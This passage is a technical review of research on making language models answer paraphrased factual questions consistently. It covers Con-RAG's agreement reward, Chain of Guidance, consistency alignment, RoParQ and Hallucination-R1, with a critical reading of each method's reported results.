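Comparing two replies position by position makes little sense once they diverge. If one reply is "Showtime" and the other begins with "It", the model should stop after the first word of one but continue the sentence in the other. Developers can avoid this problem by giving the model the same answer text under both wordings of the question and comparing its predictions for each next token. But this trains the model to copy that text's phrasing as well as its content.

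A better comparison would use the total probability of all texts that give the same answer. If $c$ is the set of those texts and $x$ is the prompt, this is

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x)$$

The KL divergence between the answer distributions for two wordings, computed over these sets, would be the free-text equivalent of Elazar and colleagues' penalty. But no one can list every text in $c$, so researchers sample a few answers and judge which ones match. A sampled text doesn't change smoothly with the model's parameters, so gradient descent can't work directly on a similarity score between two sampled texts.

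Some researchers collect matching answers and train the model to imitate them. Others give the model pairs of answers and train it to prefer the better one. Reinforcement learning is another option, and it requires only a numerical reward for each sampled answer.

### Rewarding answers that agree

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) introduced Con-RAG, which rewards agreement directly. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds documents and the model reads them before answering, so the results do not measure factual recall. The same reward could be used without documents.

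For each training question, Con-RAG works as follows:

1. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, writes six paraphrases.
2. The search program finds five Wikipedia passages for each paraphrase.
3. The model in training writes four answers to each paraphrase, choosing tokens at random.
4. Each answer earns a reward for its similarity to the answers given to the other paraphrases.
5. A reinforcement learning method called GRPO makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the average for its paraphrase, and less probable if it is below.

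With $n$ paraphrases and $g$ answers to each, the reward for answer $j$ to paraphrase $i$ is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g} \sum_{u \neq i} \sum_{m=1}^{g} \mathrm{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um})$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the answer and $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1. To save computation, the developers compare each answer with three randomly chosen answers instead of all 20.

The table below gives an invented example with three paraphrases, two answers to each, and all comparisons included. Similarity is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't.

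| Paraphrase | First answer | Reward | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which network first aired Homeland?" | Showtime | 0.75 | HBO | 0.25 |
| "Where did Homeland premiere?" | Showtime | 0.50 | Showtime | 0.50 |
| "On which channel did Homeland debut?" | Showtime | 0.75 | HBO | 0.25 |

Under the first and third paraphrases, training makes Showtime more probable and HBO less probable.

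The second paraphrase has no effect on training, because neither answer is better than the average for that paraphrase. The same would happen if the model always answered HBO to one paraphrase and Showtime to all the others. Con-RAG can correct the model's answer to a paraphrase only if the model sometimes answers that paraphrase differently.

#### Measuring similarity

Con-RAG measures similarity with BLEU, a score developed for machine translation. For short answers it uses BLEU-1, the share of words in one answer that also appear in the other, with a reduction if the first answer is shorter. This can give odd results:

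| Answer | Compared with | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| "It first aired on HBO" | "It first aired on Showtime" | 0.80 |
| "It first aired on Showtime" | "Showtime" | 0.20 |
| "Showtime" | "It first aired on Showtime" | 0.02 |

Two answers that name different networks in the same sentence pattern score higher than two that name the same network in different patterns. A model can therefore get more reward by using a uniform format, even if the networks it names don't change.

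Other measures also have problems. Con-RAG's developers tried BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the texts and tolerates different phrasing. On one dataset, accuracy and consistency stayed within a point of the BLEU results, but the graphics processors used 37% more power. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards replies to equivalent prompts for having similar entropy, which it uses to measure how much information they contain. That seems a poor fit for short factual answers, since different answers such as "Showtime" and "HBO" could have the same entropy.

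#### Adding a reward for accuracy

When right answers are available, Con-RAG can add a second reward:

$$r_{ij}^{\text{final}} = \alpha\, r_{ij} + \gamma\, \mathrm{Acc}(o_{ij}, y^{\star})$$

Here $y^{\star}$ is the right answer and $\mathrm{Acc}$ is token F1, which measures word overlap between two texts. The developers set both weights to 1. A perfect answer then scores at least 1 and an answer that shares no words with the right one scores at most 1, so agreement on a completely wrong answer can never score higher than a perfect answer.

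### What the agreement reward did without right answers

The developers trained Qwen-2.5-3B on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, with each reward alone and with both together. Exact match requires the whole reply to equal the right answer, while relaxed match accepts any reply that contains it. Both use the original wording of each question. A stronger model judged whether answers to different paraphrases were consistent.

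| Training | Exact match | Relaxed match | Consistency, each paraphrase with its own documents | Consistency, same documents for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% | 87.5% |
| Agreement reward only | 51.5% | 59.0% | 79.0% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy reward only | 54.0% | 60.4% | 75.0% | 84.1% |
| Both rewards | 60.0% | 68.0% | 81.8% | 89.5% |

With the agreement reward alone, exact match rose by 9.5 points but relaxed match rose by only 1, so most of the apparent gain in accuracy probably came from changes in answer format. The model already included the right answer in 58% of its replies, and after training it more often gave that answer without extra words.

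This run also used correct answers indirectly, because Llama-3.1-70B was given them when it paraphrased the short-answer questions. Without them, its paraphrases sometimes changed a question's meaning. On HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, an untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.0% exact match on the original questions, 36.4% on paraphrases written with access to the correct answer, and 27.4% on paraphrases written without it.

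Questions with long answers can be used to test consistency training without supplying correct answers at any stage. The developers used the agreement reward with a small KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Accuracy is the share of answers that a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged correct. ELI5 is a dataset of questions that ask for a simple explanation.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Consistency |
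|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 59.0% | 53.2% → 59.3% |
| ELI5, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% → 78.0% | 62.8% → 72.7% |
| ELI5, Qwen-2.5-3B | 38.0% → 58.0% | 35.3% → 42.8% |

Consistency rose in all three cases, but accuracy on Natural Questions fell slightly. The fall may not mean much, because scores ranged from 59% to 63% across other versions of the training that differed only in the number of answers compared for each reward. There are also no error bars, and most of the baseline scores are whole percentages, which suggests that some tests used only about 100 questions.

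Changing a decoding setting could produce most of Qwen's much larger 20-point gain on ELI5 without any training. The untrained model's accuracy on this test rose from 38% to 52% when it chose tokens with moderate randomness instead of always taking the most probable one.

The agreement reward did better on Natural Questions than a reward for BLEU similarity to a reference answer, which resulted in 52% accuracy. Con-RAG's developers conclude that agreement between paraphrases seems to be a better training signal than a single reference. A simpler explanation is that similarity to one reference is a poor measure of whether a long answer is correct. Training with the BLEU reward raised word overlap with the references from 26.9% to 37.4% while judged accuracy fell, so the model seems to have learned the references' phrasing more than their content.

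#### Does agreement filter out errors?

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* suggests two reasons why consistency training might improve accuracy. One is that it exposes the model to several wordings of a question, as data augmentation does. The other is that it acts as a regulariser against invented answers. A right answer is more likely than an invented one to recur across paraphrases and documents, so rewarding agreement should favour right answers.

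The second explanation, like majority voting, depends on the right answer being more common than any single wrong one. The paper's main evidence is the rise in exact match on TriviaQA from 42.0% to 51.5%. If the reward had replaced many invented answers with right ones, relaxed match should have risen by a similar amount, but it hardly changed. The four-point gain for Llama on ELI5 fits the explanation better, but it is small, and there was no similar gain on Natural Questions.

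The documents also make the results hard to apply to factual recall. On TriviaQA, the passages found for two paraphrases of a question overlapped by only 32.5% on average. The model could therefore have become more consistent by relying on information that appears in several sets of passages, which would be an improvement in reading rather than recall.

The two consistency columns in the TriviaQA table support this interpretation. With the agreement reward alone, consistency rose by 6 points when each paraphrase had its own documents, but by only half a point when all paraphrases had the same ones. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from handling different documents rather than different wordings. On Natural Questions, consistency also rose most for questions whose paraphrases led to very different documents, from 41.5% to 55.2%. But it rose from 68.2% to 75.5% even when the documents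 were the same, so on that dataset the model also became less sensitive to wording.

The documents may also have helped keep the TriviaQA run from collapsing without an accuracy reward. They usually contain the right answer, which may help keep the model's answers specific to each question. The developers suggest that short answers leave little room for generic replies, but BERT's accuracy collapsed under the consistency penalty alone even though its answers were only one token long, so the documents may matter more than answer length.

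Testing the trained models without documents would show whether training had changed their recall. No one seems to have published such a test, or to have trained a model with Con-RAG's reward on factual questions without documents.

### Agreement combined with right answers

On TriviaQA, adding the agreement reward to the accuracy reward raised Qwen's exact match by 6 points and its relaxed match by 7.6. This is much more than the half point of accuracy that the KL penalty added for BERT. Relaxed match is less sensitive to format, so Qwen's improvement looks like a real gain in accuracy, although it comes from one model, one dataset and possibly about 100 questions.

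The developers also compared Con-RAG with both rewards to ordinary training on paraphrases and their correct answers. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are below, with exact match first, then relaxed match. The last two datasets contain questions that require combining several facts.

| Dataset | Before training | Ordinary training | Con-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56.0% / 74.0% | 24.0% / 29.0% | 77.0% / 83.0% |
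| HotpotQA | 37.0% / 42.0% | 39.7% / 47.2% | 45.0% / 48.0% |
| MuSiQue | 8.0% / 12.0% | 22.0% / 23.0% | 23.0% / 25.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28.0% / 37.0% | 33.0% / 33.0% | 39.0% / 40.0% |

Con-RAG did best on all four datasets, but its lead in relaxed match on HotpotQA and MuSiQue was two points or less. Its lead on TriviaQA was large mainly because ordinary training badly damaged the model. The developers attribute this damage to ordinary training penalising any phrasing that differs from the reference. But learning the reference phrasing should help on a test of exact match, so a fault in the training settings seems more likely.

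Answer format also affects scores on free-text questions. After Con-RAG training, Qwen's exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA rose from 13% to 37%, while its relaxed match rose only from 36% to 37%.

Right answers also make it possible to reward agreement only when it is deserved. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a reward that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt:

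$$r_j = -\frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{CE}(s_{ji}, Q_j)$$

For $K$ sampled answers, $s_{ji}$ is close to 1 if answers $j$ and $i$ have the same meaning and close to 0 otherwise. $Q_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ is right and 0 if wrong, and CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the two numbers differ. The reward is lowest when a right answer matches no others or a wrong answer matches many. If applied across paraphrases, this reward would preserve disagreement as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer, whereas Con-RAG's agreement reward removes that sign.

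### Imitating consistent answers

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, used a stronger model, GPT-4, to write consistent answers and then trained smaller models to imitate them. GPT-4 first paraphrases a question four times and answers each version. It then shortens each answer to one or two words. Finally, for each paraphrase, it chooses from a multiple-choice list of these short answers and the known right answer.

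The last step turns a free-text question back into a choice from a short list, which makes agreement much easier. An automatic classifier judged that 48% of GPT-4's answer pairs agreed when it answered TruthfulQA questions directly, compared with 90% when it used Chain of Guidance.

Raj and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct on the resulting questions and answers, and compared them with models fine-tuned without Chain of Guidance. The questions came without documents. The table shows the average agreement score from the same classifier on held-out TruthfulQA questions.

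| Training | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.218 | 0.216 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.232 | 0.236 |
| LoRA adapters with Chain of Guidance | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| All parameters | 0.388 | 0.501 |
| All parameters with Chain of Guidance | 0.421 | 0.531 |

The best models were about twice as consistent as the originals, but ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters accounted for 84% of the gain for Llama 2 and 90% for Llama 3. Chain of Guidance added only about 0.03 to consistency in each comparison.

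Human annotators also checked whether the answers from Llama 2 with LoRA adapters were correct:

| Training | Accuracy over all wordings | Pairs of paraphrases with both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 32.6% |
| LoRA adapters | 52.3% | 32.5% |
| LoRA adapters with Chain of Guidance | 53.1% | 34.7% |

Chain of Guidance added 0.8 points to average accuracy and 2.2 points to the share of pairs with both answers right. The test set had about 82 questions in five wordings each, so 0.8 points is roughly three more correct answers. Raj and colleagues don't report accuracy under the worst wording.

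Even a larger gain would not show that the models had recovered facts they already stored, because the training data included the right answers as options, and GPT-4 may also have supplied facts that the smaller models did not know. Fine-tuning also made the models clearly worse at GSM8K, a set of math problems.

### Preferring the better of two answers

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) combined paraphrase augmentation with preference training. After the augmentation stage, the model responded to several wordings of each instruction and scored each of its own responses 0 if it was the wrong type of answer, 1 if it was the right type but incorrect, and 2 if it was correct.

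Training then compares each correct response $j$ with every lower-graded response $i$ to the same input. If $p$ is the log-probability of a response, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

This term is zero when the model already assigns the correct response a higher probability. A second term trains the model to imitate the response with the highest grade.

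Zhao and colleagues call the grades self-rewards, but the grading prompt includes the correct response, so the method uses correct answers in both stages. The loss does not check whether responses agree with one another. If every wording produces the same wrong answer, there is no correct response to prefer and the ranking loss is zero.

The test covered 56 language tasks, such as writing titles and judging whether one sentence follows from another, but did not measure factual recall. GPT-4 judged whether responses to different wordings of the same prompt were consistent, and ROUGE-L measured how closely they matched the correct response.

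| Model | Measure | Untrained | Original wordings | Several wordings | With preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Consistency | 64.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| | ROUGE-L | 12.7 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 41.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | Consistency | 71.5% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 81.0% |
| | ROUGE-L | 6.3 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 35.0 |

In all four models tested, preference training raised consistency by 1.2 to 5.5 points and ROUGE-L by 0.7 to 3.4 points. Average quality therefore improved, but Zhao and colleagues report no scores for the worst-performing wording. The preference stage also added three passes through the data, and they did not test whether additional ordinary training would have had the same effect.

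Neither Chain of Guidance nor consistency alignment did well in the Con-RAG experiments, which adapted them to long answers with retrieved documents. On Natural Questions, Llama's judged accuracy fell from 61% to 48% with Chain of Guidance and to 53% with consistency alignment, and consistency also fell slightly. Both methods were designed for models without retrieved documents, so these results may be due as much to the adaptation as to the methods.

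### Questions answered without documents

The most relevant evidence on factual recall comes from experiments that give the model no documents. Two recent experiments of this kind trained models on correct answers and paraphrases, without a loss term for agreement.

#### Checking a paraphrase before answering

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained models to restate a question, check that their answer still holds, and then explain their choice. The questions are multiple-choice, so answers are easy to grade even though the model writes free text. They cover general knowledge and mathematics, and each has an original wording and two paraphrases.

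Choi measures consistency with a score called XParaCon. For each question, this takes the standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings, then averages over questions and converts the result to a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{XParaCon} = -\log_2(\text{average standard deviation})$$

An increase of 1 means that the average deviation has halved.

| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | XParaCon | Mathematics: accuracy | XParaCon |
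|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 2.19 → 2.63 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 1.92 → 2.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 2.66 → 2.85 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 2.73 → 2.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 2.85 → 2.92 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.49 → 4.86 |

Average accuracy on general knowledge rose by 1.7 to 3.8 points. In mathematics, Llama became more consistent but 5.3 points less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but less consistent. The spread between wordings can shrink because the worst wording improves or because the best one gets worse. Choi doesn't report accuracy under the worst wording, so it's unclear which happened.

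The trained models also had an advantage in the test because their prompt told them to write a paraphrase and check their answer against it, while the untrained models' prompt did not. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from training. Giving the untrained models the same prompt would have been a better comparison.

The improvement for Llama is also hard to interpret because Choi kept only questions that the untrained Llama reliably answered correctly under one or two of the three wordings. Some of that inconsistency was probably accidental, so almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent on these questions. This may be why Llama's average deviation on general knowledge fell by 26%, compared with 12% for Mistral and 5% for Qwen.

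#### Training on paraphrases chosen to cause errors

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) test factual recall more directly in *Hallucination-R1*. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write difficult paraphrases, using two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage rewarded paraphrases that kept the question's meaning and differed from one another. The second also required them to make another model answer incorrectly. A paraphrase received no reward if a judge model classified it as changing the question's meaning.

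These paraphrases caused errors even in much stronger models. On SimpleQuestions, a collection of short factual questions, GPT-5 got 10% of the questions it had originally answered correctly wrong after one paraphrase. For 26%, it answered at least one of five paraphrases wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 40% and 87%.

Some of these errors may occur because the paraphrase changed the question's meaning. A model rewarded for causing errors is also rewarded for changes in meaning that the judge misses. On TruthfulQA, the judge accepted 87% of the first paraphrases, and human annotators accepted 83% of a smaller sample.

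Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on paraphrases of SimpleQuestions, each paired with the correct answer. They tested it on other SimpleQuestions items and on PopQA, a different set of factual questions, with up to eight paraphrases per question. The table shows results for paraphrases from their own model and from DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training for this task.

| Dataset | Source of test paraphrases | Average accuracy | Right under every paraphrase | Right under at least one |
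|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Hallucination-R1 | 21.2% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| SimpleQuestions | DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6% → 26.3% | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| PopQA | Hallucination-R1 | 14.3% → 17.0% | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |
| PopQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9% → 17.9% | 6.1% → 10.6% | 26.5% → 24.5% |

Average accuracy rose, but the share of questions answered correctly under every paraphrase rose much more. The gains also appeared on PopQA and with paraphrases generated by other models, so the trained model did not just adapt to one style of question.

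However, fewer questions had a right answer under at least one paraphrase after training. With DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases of SimpleQuestions, the share of questions that the model answered correctly under some wordings but not others fell from 36.3% to 17.6%. The share it answered correctly under every wording rose by 12.6 points, and the share it never answered correctly rose by 6.1 points.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the model mainly became more reliable on questions it could already answer, rather than learning new facts. The decline in the last column supports this conclusion, although some of the gain on SimpleQuestions could come from learning which answers are common in that dataset. They did not train a comparison model on ordinary paraphrases or on the original questions alone, so it is unclear whether paraphrases designed to cause errors work better than simpler training data.
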